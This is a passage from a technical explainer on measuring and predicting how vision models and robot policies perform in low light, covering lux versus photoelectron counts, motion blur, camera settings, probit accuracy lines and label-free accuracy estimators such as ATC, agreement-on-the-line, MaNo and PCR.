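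Some of the failures at 25 lux came from pictures that were too dark for the model but still contained usable information. When the researchers brightened the pictures with a program called RetinexNet, and trained the model on pictures brightened in the same way, success on the main task rose from 0% to 25%. Unfamiliarity may also have contributed, because the model's training included no demonstrations below 40 lux. Training on artificially darkened and blurred pictures helped only a little, raising success at 25 lux from 2.5% to 12.5%.

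The version with event signals also failed abruptly, but at a much lower light level. It succeeded 85% of the time at 6 lux, 80% at 4 lux and 35% at 2 lux, where sensor noise began to mask the events. A logistic curve through the first two results would have predicted 69% at 2 lux.

### Full marks in good light

Extrapolation is even less reliable if the model has scored 100% in every test so far. Both versions in the first table scored 100% at 100 lux, but at 75 lux one still scored 100% while the other dropped to 65%. A buyer who had only the results at 100 lux could not have known which version would do worse.

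For example, suppose two models follow the logistic formula with k = 4, one with its midpoint at 10 lux and the other at 40 lux. At 100 lux, their true success rates are 99.99% and 97.5%, so even the second has a 78% chance of a perfect score on 10 positions. At 25 lux, the first succeeds 97.5% of the time and the second 13%.

More trials at 100 lux would eventually distinguish a 99.99% success rate from a 97.5% one. But a model with a steeper slope could have a midpoint of 40 lux and still almost never fail at 100 lux, so the tester would also have to know the slope, which they can't learn from perfect scores. To find the drop, the tester has to keep dimming the lights until the model starts to fail.

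### Why lux is a poor axis

Cowling tested four robot models, including SmolVLA and π0.5, at an average of 519 lux and then 45 lux. The models succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in the brighter light and 19 of 40 in the dimmer light. The test was too small to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points, but a drop of 20 or more is unlikely.

Automatic exposure in both cameras explains most of this. The average brightness of their pictures fell by only 3% and 19% while the room got 11.5 times darker, so the models never had to work with very dark pictures. Cowling's result is also a flat stretch of the kind described above. An automatic camera can compensate only until it reaches its longest exposure and highest gain, and tests at 45 lux don't show the light level at which that happens.

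Other cameras fail at different light levels. *IRIS* (2024) describes a ring-worn camera that recognizes household devices and began to fail only at around 1 lux. The position of the light meter also affects the measurement. Zhai and colleagues measured the light at the camera, whereas Cowling measured it at six points and found that it dimmed by a factor of 7.7 to 13.6, depending on the point and the pair of test runs.

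The number of photoelectrons per pixel is a better axis because it describes what reaches the sensor:

photoelectrons per pixel ∝ illuminance × reflectance × exposure time × cell area × efficiency / (f-number)²

Reflectance is the share of light that the object reflects, efficiency is the share of photons that the cell turns into electrons, and the f-number is the lens's focal length divided by the width of its opening. If performance depended only on the number of photoelectrons, a tester could convert the curve from one camera to another. The midpoint of 28 lux applies to an exposure of 10 milliseconds at f/1.8. It would move to about 9 lux with an exposure of 1/30 of a second, or to about 69 lux with the original exposure and a narrower f/2.8 lens.

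The formula doesn't include distance because a surface farther away sends less light into the lens but its image also covers fewer pixels, and the two effects cancel. But the smaller image makes the object harder to recognize. In the simulated scenes of Yee and colleagues, YOLO and the smaller vision-language models fell below 80% accuracy at 23 metres even in ideal light, so a curve measured at 5 metres doesn't apply there.

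Photoelectrons are not a complete description either:

- Contrast. A dark coat against a dark wall needs more light than a pale one.
- Gain. The two synthetic curves that Pais and colleagues measured had the same electron counts, but the scores differed greatly depending on whether the gain was adjusted.
- Read noise. With a sensor that counts single photons, Gnanasambandam and Chan (2020), in *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors*, classified images at about one photon per pixel.
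- Other lights in the scene. *PaniCar* (2025) measured how confident four detectors were that they saw a car. In the dark, their confidence stayed high while the car's emergency lights were off but became unstable when the lights were flashing.

#### Motion blur

Zhai and colleagues measured a separate curve for performance against the blur from longer exposures by changing the exposure time and the light together. None of the models had been trained on blurred pictures.

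| Exposure (milliseconds) | Pick and place, pictures only | Pick and place, with events | Sorting, pictures only | Sorting, with events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 77.5% | 95% |
| 200 | 85% | 100% | 75% | 85% |
| 300 | 40% | 85% | 52.5% | 85% |
| 500 | 15% | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 25% | 5% | 32.5% |

At 2.5 lux, the camera would need a 300-millisecond exposure to collect as much light as it does in 10 milliseconds at 75 lux. Based on photoelectron count alone, the model should then succeed every time, as it did at 75 lux, but with that much blur it succeeded only 40% of the time. A 100-millisecond exposure would allow the arm to work at 7.5 lux with little harm from blur, at least on the main task. With faster movement, the exposure could be lengthened much less before blur became a problem.

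#### Camera settings in ImageNet-ES

The effect of camera settings can be far larger than that of the lights. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built a dark room with two ceiling lamps, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed each of them with many combinations of gain, exposure time and lens opening. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original test pictures correctly. On the photographs, its accuracy was:

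| Camera settings | Lamps on | Lamps off |
|---|---|---|
| Five best | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Automatic exposure | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Five worst | 4.5% | 6.2% |

Switching off the lamps lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points in any row, while the choice of camera settings changed it by more than 70. The comparison understates the effect of darkness because the screen emits its own light. A later version of the dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, therefore uses printed pictures and six lighting arrangements. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced this version and Lens, a program that chooses the camera settings that make the classifier most confident.

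For *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues photographed 20 of the same pictures in their own laboratory. With automatic exposure, 12 classifiers averaged 28% accuracy on the published photographs and 54% in an imitation of the original setup. The average rose to 88% when the researchers printed the pictures larger and zoomed in. Lens beat automatic exposure by about 21 points on the published photographs but was slightly worse in all four new setups. A curve from one laboratory may therefore reflect the print size, framing and camera as much as the light, even if its lux values are precise.

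### How dark a test should go

A test has to stop somewhere, and one proposal is to use human vision as the limit. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require that a change to an image should not affect a model's decision if it does not affect a person's. They set the limit in three steps:

1. They altered photographs to different degrees and used a measure of image quality to score each change from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information lost).
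2. About 2,000 people looked at original and altered pictures for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether they showed a car.
3. The limit was the score at which people's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. For brightness changes to ImageNet pictures, it was 0.87.

A model passes if the tester can be 95% confident that its accuracy on pictures within the limit is no lower than on the originals. This rule is strict enough that ResNet-50 failed it for image noise with an estimated loss of less than half a percentage point, because the loss could have been as high as 1.5 points.

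Human vision is a sensible minimum for a machine that replaces a human driver or guard, but it is a less suitable limit for testing. A person who looks for longer than 0.2 seconds may see more, and a machine can sometimes use pictures that people can't, as GPT-4o did with Park and colleagues' darkened images. Objects were barely visible in the robot arm's pictures below 75 lux, yet the arm succeeded 80% of the time at 40 lux.

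The darkness that occurs at a site is a better guide. *3L-D* (2026) photographs each scene once in normal light and again at five standard night levels, using lamps that reproduce each level's colour spectrum. These night levels are in thousandths of a lux, while the lowest setting in the main robot arm experiment is 20 lux. Even a street with lamps can be much darker than 20 lux, so an operator there would still have to extrapolate.

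### When interpolation is defensible

Estimating performance between two tested light levels requires a much weaker assumption than estimating it outside the tested range. If the model never does better in less light, its success rate at 37 lux must lie between its rates at 35 and 40 lux, whatever the shape of the curve.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) test models on images altered to many different degrees and fit a performance curve that can fall at any rate but never rise. This revealed weaknesses that ImageNet-C, which uses five fixed severities, had missed.

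Interpolation is reasonable under a few conditions:

- The camera, its settings and its software are the same at both levels, and it doesn't switch to infrared or another mode between them.
- Distances, contrast and lamps are similar.
- More light really does help. *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017) tested four older detectors at 50, 400 and 3,200 lux and found that performance generally rose with the light and then fell.
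- Both levels have enough independent trials, since the limits are only as certain as the results at each end.

The two light levels must also be close enough together for the range between their results to be useful. The robot arm's success rate fell from 70% to 0% when the light dropped by less than a third, from 35 to 25 lux. A tester who halved the light at each step might have measured 80% at 40 lux and 0% at 20, and would know only that the rate at 30 lux was somewhere between the two. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting a curve's estimate of 40%, and a few more trials at 30 lux would narrow it.

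The same assumption also helps a tester decide where to run a limited number of trials. If more light never hurts performance, 300 independent trials without a failure at the darkest level put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate at that level and at every brighter one. The firm with the car park camera could therefore run most of its night trials in the darkest corner that visitors use and keep some for places with headlights or bright lamps, where more light may not help.

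## Predicting night accuracy from the record of other models

Older models' night results can help predict a new model's night accuracy if night accuracy depends on daytime accuracy in a regular way.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained models on one dataset, then measured each model's accuracy on new images from the same source and on images from a different source. They plotted one accuracy against the other, with a point for each model, and for many distribution shifts the points lay close to a straight line. The study covered about 3,000 trained models, from neural networks to simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images.

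### The probit line

The points fit a line best after a probit transform. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the value that has that share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) below it. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 97.7% has a probit of about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, much as log odds do.

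For day and night, the line would be:

Φ⁻¹(night accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(day accuracy) + intercept

The table shows how well such lines fit the models' scores under some of the shifts Miller and colleagues tested. R² is the share of the variation in the models' probit-scaled scores on the shifted data that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Familiar images | Shifted images | Models | R² |
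|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Other wildlife cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
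| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Other wildlife cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Training for longer, adding training images from the same source and changing the training settings moved models along the line but not off it. A new model that differs from the old ones only in these ways should therefore land on the same line, which makes the result attractive for prediction.

The highest R² values somewhat overstate how well the line predicts, though. They come from sets of models that range from very poor to very good, and a line easily accounts for differences that large. A buyer usually compares a few good models with similar scores, and within that narrow range the scatter around the line matters much more.

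### From a daytime score to a night score

A tester could apply the method as follows:

1. Collect labelled day and night images.
2. Run many earlier models on both sets.
3. Convert all the accuracies to probits and fit a line.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the day images and read its night accuracy from the line.

Suppose the line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.8, and the new model is 90% accurate by day. The probit of 90% is 1.28, so:

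0.9 × 1.28 − 0.8 ≈ 0.35

Φ(0.35) ≈ 64%

The same line gives these predictions for other daytime scores:

| Day accuracy | Predicted night accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 48% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 75% |
| 98% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Even if every earlier model lay exactly on this line, with an R² of 1, a model that is 90% accurate by day would still lose 26 points at night. A strong correlation means that night accuracy is predictable, but it could still be very low. The lines that Miller and colleagues found also differed from the line of equal accuracy, and models typically did worse on the shifted images.

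The prediction is more precise when the earlier models lie closer to the fitted line. If the probits of their night accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.4, an R² of 0.99 would put the new model's night accuracy between about 61% and 67%, with 95% confidence. The range would be 53% to 74% with an R² of 0.881, the value for the pretrained wildlife models, and 42% to 82% with an R² of 0.536, the value for the models trained from scratch. These ranges ignore any error in the fitted line.

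Error in the daytime score also makes the night prediction less certain. The car park camera detected 98% of people at noon, so this invented line would predict 85% at midnight, but sampling error in the noon test alone widens that to a range of 82% to 88%. If a model makes no errors by day, the probit of its daytime accuracy is infinite, so the line predicts a perfect score at night.

The main limitation is that the method needs labelled night images. A tester who has them can run the new model on them, which is more reliable than predicting its accuracy from any fitted line. The method is most useful when other people have the night images, or when a night test is expensive to repeat, as with the pedestrian braking tests on a track.

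The method also extends only to new models, not to untested conditions. Miller and colleagues expect that if one shift produces a straight line, similar shifts will too, but each line can have its own slope and intercept. A tester therefore can't use a line from lit streets to work out how steeply accuracy falls on unlit ones.

### Where the line fails

In some experiments by Miller and colleagues, models' accuracy on familiar images poorly predicted their accuracy on shifted ones. In one, models checked tissue samples for tumours, and the shifted samples came from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar samples had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% on samples from the new hospital. The relationship was still weak after averaging each model over ten training runs, with an R² of 0.39.

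One possible cause is that many of the test images came from the same few slides. Miller and colleagues tested this idea by building test sets from altered copies of a few CIFAR-10 images. The line fitted very poorly when each class had only one or two distinct originals and much better when it had hundreds. A night set with thousands of frames from a few streets could have the same problem.

Artificial noise is another exception, and probably the one most relevant to low light. R² fell to 0.44 when the researchers added random noise independently to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, but rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels tended to vary together.

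They explain the difference with a simplified mathematical model that has two classes and a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and picks a class by the sign of the total. Its accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ(distance between the class averages along the classifier's direction / (2 × spread of the data in that direction))

Taking the probit of a classifier's accuracy recovers the ratio of distance to spread. If a shift multiplies the distance by α and the spread by γ for every classifier, it multiplies every ratio by α/γ, and all the classifiers lie on a line with that slope. If the shift increases the spread by a larger factor in some directions than in others, classifiers that rely on different features lose different amounts of accuracy and no longer lie on one line.

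Low light reduces the distance and increases the relative noise, so a line with a slope below 1 is a natural guess. The line may fit poorly, though, because sensor noise is largely independent from pixel to pixel before the camera processes the image, which resembles the case that fitted badly. Many corruptions fitted a line better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the poor result may not carry over to larger photographs.

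A daytime test that shares scenes with the training data can make good and bad models look equally accurate. Something similar happened with an earlier version of the wildlife data, which had images from the same burst in both the training set and the familiar test set. Pretrained models all scored high on the familiar images, but their scores on images from other cameras varied widely.

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from another, usually larger dataset, can also put a model on a different line. Models pretrained on ImageNet fell on the original line for the satellite images but on a different one for the wildlife cameras. ImageNet models tested on CIFAR-10 without further training had accuracies on the two test sets that were closer to equal than those of models trained on CIFAR-10. A line fitted to small models trained only on daytime images could therefore be wrong for a VLM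 trained on a vast set of web images.

Training on dark images has a similar effect. In Loh and Chan's experiment, replacing half of the bright training photographs with dark ones barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy on bright images but greatly improved it on dark ones. A line that predicts dark-image accuracy from bright-image accuracy would give both versions nearly the same prediction, so it could not be accurate for both.

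### Accuracy on the wrong line

The correlation can reverse, so that models with better scores on familiar images do worse on shifted ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how wrong training labels, together with nuisance features, can cause this. Nuisance features are image properties irrelevant to the task, such as pavement texture when the task is to find people.

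1. Some training labels are wrong. The useful features point to the correct label, so a model can't use them to reproduce the wrong one.
2. Training continues until the model reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. To do so, it gives weight to nuisance features that happen to distinguish the mislabelled images.
3. On new images from the same source, these weights may do little harm. More training data still improves accuracy there, but it also brings more wrong labels to memorize, so the model relies on more nuisance features.
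4. A shift changes the nuisance features. If the changes mostly push against the model's weights, many small effects add up.
5. The total push reverses the model's decision on images that it had classified correctly by a small margin.

Suppose a model gives 200 nuisance features a weight of 0.01 each, and the shift moves each feature by one unit in the harmful direction. The model's score then falls by 2, which reverses every decision that had a margin below 2. A model that memorized fewer wrong labels might have such weights on only 20 features, so its score would fall by 0.2.

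Sanyal and colleagues tested this on satellite images, using a version of the dataset in which the type of building or land use correlated with the region of the world. They added wrong labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks of various configurations. Among networks that had memorized all the labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar images had lower accuracy on shifted ones. The correlation was positive without the wrong labels, and positive but weaker when training ended before the networks had memorized all the labels.

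A label noise level of 0.5 is extreme, and daytime driving images are probably labelled far more accurately. The mathematical result also assumes that the shift doesn't affect the useful features, but darkness weakens them too. The experiments therefore show that a reversal is possible, but not that it is likely between day and night. Label noise is a greater concern in night training images, given the labelling errors that Sakaridis and colleagues found in BDD100K.

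*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) attributes inverse correlations more to spurious features, which help on familiar data but mislead after a shift. For instance, a model might find people partly by the shadows they cast in sunlight. Relying more on shadows could raise its daytime score and lower its night score, even if every training label was right. The paper argues that larger shifts are more likely to break the positive correlation because they make more features misleading, although it describes this ordering as informal. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, spurious features alone did not reverse the correlation.

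The relation between day and night accuracy may also be curved. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped relation between accuracies on different subgroups when spurious correlations are present. A straight line fitted to models at one end of such a curve would mispredict the accuracy of models at the other end.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good overall fit between models' accuracy on familiar images and on shifted ones can hide subsets where the usual positive correlation breaks down. Their method searches the shifted images for such subsets. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how Salaudeen trained thousands of models and looked for images that the models that did best on familiar data got wrong. Because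 the method looks for exceptions, finding some is less surprising than finding them in subsets chosen beforehand. Still, if a night set mixes lit squares with unlit alleys, night accuracy could rise in a straight line with daytime accuracy even if the best daytime models did worst in the alleys. A tester should fit a separate line for each night condition that matters.

### Evidence from night images and recent models

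Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the probit line on a large set of models with real day and night photographs. The rendered images of Yee and colleagues allow a rough check. Of the seven models in the earlier table of their results, gemma-3-4b scored 100% by day and so has no finite probit. A line fitted to the other six has a slope of 0.41, an intercept of −0.19 and an R² of 0.83. Predicting each of the six from the other five gives errors of up to 10.4 points. The largest error is for Perception-LM-3B, which had a predicted night accuracy of 63.8% but scored 53.4%. The line would predict a night accuracy of 100% for gemma-3-4b, which scored 86%.

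Six models are too few to test whether daytime accuracy reliably predicts night accuracy, but the line's errors are large enough to matter to a buyer. The line would predict night scores even less accurately at close range, where nine models had nearly identical daytime scores but very different night scores.

Studies of real night images compare too few models to fit a line, but they suggest that the line would depend on the task and the camera. In *WILDS* (2020), models that only had to name the kinds of object in BDD100K driving scenes did slightly better on non-daytime images than on a mix of daytime and non-daytime images. The researchers suggest that at night, recognizing tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around a car. The models had also trained on roughly equal numbers of daytime and non-daytime images.

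*ShadowWolf* (2025) compared 806 daytime and 334 night images from wildlife cameras and found that wolf detection was generally better at night. The camera's infrared lamp reaches only about 15 metres, so distant wolves, which the detector missed by day, were not counted as misses at night. In contrast, *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) found that three kinds of model trained only on daytime images all failed substantially at detecting signs at night.

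Recent work on VLMs gives further reason for caution, although it concerns shifts other than low light. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, compared 18 VLMs on questions about whether an object was in a picture. The models' ranking on questions about random objects was almost unrelated to their ranking on questions about absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room (rank correlation −0.15). Darkness could create more cases of the second kind if models guess from the scene when they can't see the object.

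Mohammad and Younis predict a model's error in a new setting by adding two terms: its error on familiar questions, and its reliance on a misleading cue multiplied by how often that cue misleads in the new setting. They measure reliance by editing 100 familiar images. On new images from two collections where most questions were misleading, choosing a model this way gave an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when they chose by familiar error alone. The method did not help on a third collection, COCO. To use a similar method for night, a tester would have to measure how much each model relies on features that darkness removes. The tester would still need some labelled night images to calibrate the estimate of how often darkness removes those features.

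## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled night images

Fitting a probit line requires labelled night images, which a camera's operator rarely has. But after a few nights of recording, the operator has plenty of unlabelled ones. Suppose a model sorts each frame into a few classes, such as person, vehicle or neither. The operator has 2,000 labelled day images, on which the model's error rate is 8%, and 1,000 unlabelled night images. Several methods estimate the model's night accuracy from its outputs on the night images.

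Most methods for estimating accuracy without labels use the model's confidence. A classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into shares that add up to 100%. The largest share is its confidence. The simplest estimate of night accuracy is the average confidence on the night images. However, neural networks tend to be overconfident, and Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, found that this estimate was consistently higher than the true performance.

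### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which counts images instead of averaging their confidence:

1. Run the model on the labelled day images and calculate its error rate.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of day images below it equals that error rate.
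3. Run the model on the night images. The share below the same threshold is the estimated night error rate.

In the example, the model gets 160 day images wrong, so the operator sets the threshold so that 160 day images fall below it. If 300 of the 1,000 night images fall below it, the estimated night accuracy is 70%.

The 160 day images below the threshold are not necessarily the ones the model got wrong. Some unconfident answers are right and some confident ones are wrong, and the threshold only makes these two groups the same size. For any set of images:

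estimated error − true error = share right but below the threshold − share wrong but above it

On daytime images, the share of answers that are confident but wrong equals the share that are unconfident but right. ATC's estimate is accurate at night only if these two shares are still equal. Suppose the model answers 1,000 night images, 700 of them confidently, and 80 of the 300 unconfident answers are right. ATC estimates an accuracy of 70%, which is correct if 80 of the confident answers are wrong. If 380 of them are wrong, the true accuracy is 40%, but ATC's estimate is still 70%.

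Garg and colleagues replaced the highest share with negative entropy, which also reflects how the model spreads the remaining shares over the other classes. They also used temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant chosen to make the model's confidence match its accuracy on familiar images.

### How accurate ATC has been

In 2022, ATC was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. These are average errors in percentage points, with temperature scaling for both methods and negative entropy for ATC:

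| Training images and shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, separately collected images | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, synthetic corruptions | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images, natural shift | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| 13 broad classes, types of object absent from training | 21.6 | 6.6 |
| 26 classes of non-living things, types absent from training | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC did best when the new images resembled the old ones and worst when the classes contained unfamiliar things. None of these tests used night photographs.

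ATC still did fairly well in the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, which covered two sets of small photographs with synthetic corruptions and one of skin lesion images from different institutions. Its average error was 4.4 points, against 7.3 for temperature-scaled average confidence. Combining ATC with temperature scaling and a separate threshold for each class reduced the error to 2.9 points. The classifiers were all versions of ResNet, and Li and colleagues leave multimodal models, which include VLMs, to future work.

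The same study has a less encouraging result for the car park. Li and colleagues also estimated sensitivity, the share of cases in a class that the model gets right. For the class "person", the miss rate is 100% minus sensitivity. Even with their best combination of methods, the sensitivity estimates were off by an average of 15.8 points. An estimate of overall accuracy can therefore be quite good even when the estimated miss rate is nearly useless.

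### When a model is confidently wrong in the dark

ATC counts a wrong answer as right if the model is confident enough, and low light may well produce confident wrong answers. On the darkest images in DarkQA, one VLM answered "black" to most questions about colour. If a model is confident in stock answers like this, ATC's estimate will be much too high.

*OODBench* (2026) reports a similar problem with CLIP and BLIP2, two models that relate images to text. On unusual images, both often had high confidence when they wrongly classified an object as not belonging to its category. The study did not test low light, so it doesn't show how common such errors are at night.

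Garg and colleagues describe a simplified case with artificial data, in which one feature determines the class and another only correlates with it. ATC remains accurate if the correlation changes, but it can overestimate accuracy if the strongest values of the first feature disappear. Darkness may have a similar effect, since it weakens the contrast that separates a person from the background.

One remedy is to compare the mix of classes the model predicts with a reference mix. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests a method called POT, which uses the mix in the training data as its reference. Average confidence became less reliable as the mix of predicted classes shifted, whereas most of POT's errors stayed below 10 points. A similar check might catch a camera that detects nobody all night. But car parks are emptier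 at night, so to interpret the result the operator would need to know how many people came.

### Agreement between models

Another approach is to compare the answers of several models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied how often two neural networks give the same answer. They found that when accuracies on familiar and shifted images lie on a probit line, the networks' rates of agreement lie on nearly the same line. Calculating agreement requires no labels, so an operator can estimate the line as follows:

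1. Run several networks on the day and night images.
2. For each pair, calculate how often they agree by day and at night, and convert both rates to probits.
3. Fit a line to the results. If the points are widely scattered, don't trust the estimate.
4. Apply the line's slope and intercept to a model's measured day accuracy.

For example, suppose three pairs of networks agree on 95%, 90% and 85% of day images, and on 75%, 64% and 55% of night images. The line has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.8. A model with 92% accuracy by day would therefore have an estimated accuracy of 68% at night.

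A more accurate version, ALine-D, also uses how often the model being assessed agrees with the others on the shifted images. It needs at least three models, but they can be copies of one network saved at different points in its training. With such copies, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on a newer version of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

With a larger collection of separately trained models, Baek and colleagues compared ALine-D with ATC. The errors below are in percentage points.

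| Shifted images | R² of the accuracy line | ALine-D error | ATC error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.995 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 0.263 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

Both methods worked well when accuracy followed a line and worse when it didn't. On the wildlife images, plain average confidence had an error of 4.5 points, smaller than either method's, although it did much worse on most other shifts. Baek and colleagues also note that ATC is generally inaccurate for models that perform poorly on the shifted images, and many models perform poorly at night.

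The main advantage of agreement is the check in step 3, which ATC lacks. Widely scattered agreement rates suggest that the accuracies don't follow a line either. This pattern has been observed but not proven. The slopes matched only for neural networks; with other classifiers, such as random forests, agreement and accuracy followed different lines.

The check also can't rule out shared errors. Networks trained on similar daytime images may all give the same wrong answer for a person in a dark coat. In an extreme case, three models could agree on every night image and all be wrong on the same 40%. The operator might notice complete agreement, but if the models shared fewer errors, the line could look normal and still overestimate accuracy.

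### Estimating accuracy from the logits

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, use the full set of logits. Their method, MaNo, turns the logits for each image into shares, raises every share to the fourth power, averages over all images and classes, and takes the fourth root:

score = (average of share⁴)^(1/4)

With ten classes, the score is 0.56 if the model always gives one class its entire share, and 0.10 if it always spreads the shares evenly.

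The usual conversion from logits to shares uses an exponential function, which can greatly magnify errors in the logits. When a model seems uncertain about a set of images overall, MaNo replaces the exponential of a logit q with 1 + q + q²/2, which grows more slowly.

MaNo assumes that the boundaries between classes pass through regions with few images, so an image far from a boundary is probably on the correct side. It also assumes that the shift doesn't distort the logits enough to scramble the order of the classes. On three collections of pictures in different styles, such as photographs and sketches, MaNo's score had average R² values of 0.85 to 0.90 with true accuracy, compared with 0.48 to 0.51 for ATC. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the difference was small, with 0.993 for MaNo and 0.976 for ATC.

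An R² near 1 means a straight line can convert the score into an accuracy, but the operator still needs labelled shifted images to find that line. In one test, Xie and colleagues fitted the line on synthetically corrupted ImageNet pictures. An operator could do the same with darkened day images, though the line might be different for real night images.

Other estimators use gradients, which measure how much a network's parameters would change if the network trained on its own answers. They can fail in the same way, because a confident answer produces a small gradient whether it is right or wrong.

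### Missed objects in detection

A classifier gives an answer for every image, but an object detector reports only the objects it finds. If it misses a person, it produces no box and so no confidence score to include in the average. A detector that finds one obvious person and misses three others can therefore have high average confidence.

A few estimators are designed for detectors. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) introduced box stability (BoS), which switches off random features inside the detector and measures how much its boxes change. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, use the many overlapping candidate boxes that a detector produces before it keeps the best ones. Their method, PCR, combines two measurements:

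- Reliability. If the candidates around a confident final box are confident too, the detection is probably right.
- Consistency. If an unconfident final box closely matches the location of its candidates, the detector has probably settled on a place with no object.

PCR then uses a line to convert these measurements into an estimated mean average precision. Yoo and colleagues fitted the line on altered copies of labelled image collections and tested it on a collection they had left out. For cars, the ten collections included ExDark, so the study is a rare test on real low-light photographs. The table averages the errors over four detectors and two ways of altering the images. The last row shows the error without an estimator, for comparison.

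| Method | Average error, all ten collections | Average error, ExDark |
|---|---|---|
| PCR | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| BoS | 0.069 | 0.050 |
| ATC, adapted to boxes | 0.092 | 0.039 |
| Average confidence | 0.093 | 0.040 |
| Guessing the detector's average on the other nine collections | 0.052 | 0.062 |

The detectors' true scores on ExDark ranged from 0.26 to 0.32, so PCR's error was less than a tenth of the score. All four methods beat the guess on ExDark, but across all ten collections only PCR beat it, and only slightly. The guess did well because the detectors' scores were fairly similar across the collections.

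PCR has the most difficulty with a detector that has almost stopped working. When Yoo and colleagues tested it on the tenth of the images where each detector did worst, its error rose to about 0.13. A separate line for very low scores reduced the error to 0.056, but an operator would have to know that the detector was failing before using it. PCR also still depends on the detector's boxes, so it can't measure a miss when noise obscures a person so much that the detector produces no candidate boxes nearby.

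### What unlabelled images can't settle

Better estimators can't solve this problem completely. Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, accuracy on night images is identifiable from labelled day images and unlabelled night images only if those images determine how labels depend on inputs at night. Otherwise, more than one accuracy value is consistent with the data, even with an unlimited supply of both kinds of image.

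Suppose 1,000 night frames are almost black and the model answers "nobody" to all of them. If the car park was empty throughout, the model's accuracy is 100%. If 300 of the frames contain a person hidden by darkness, its accuracy is 70%. The frames could look the same in both cases, so any estimator that uses only the day data, the night frames and the model's outputs has to give the same estimate for both.

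The proof generalizes this example. If the night images could be labelled in two different ways, at least one classifier will be more accurate under one labelling than the other, and the data can't show which labelling is right. Conversely, anyone who could estimate the accuracy of every possible classifier could find the best one. Estimating accuracy for all classifiers is therefore as hard as learning to label the new images correctly.

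Two common assumptions make accuracy identifiable, but neither suits real darkness:

- Covariate shift. The mix of images changes, but an image that could occur in both conditions has the same chance of each label in both. Every new image must also lie within the support of the old ones.
- Label shift. The classes become more or less common, but the images within each class stay the same. People would have to look the same at night as by day, only with more or fewer of them.

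The same unlabelled images can imply different error rates under the two assumptions, so no estimator can be right under both in every case. The low errors reported for ATC are consistent with this, and suggest that many of the tested shifts left the relationship between confidence and accuracy mostly intact. Li and colleagues found their method informative for changes of scanner or site, but recommend a small labelled sample when a shift may have changed that relationship.

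#### Importance weighting

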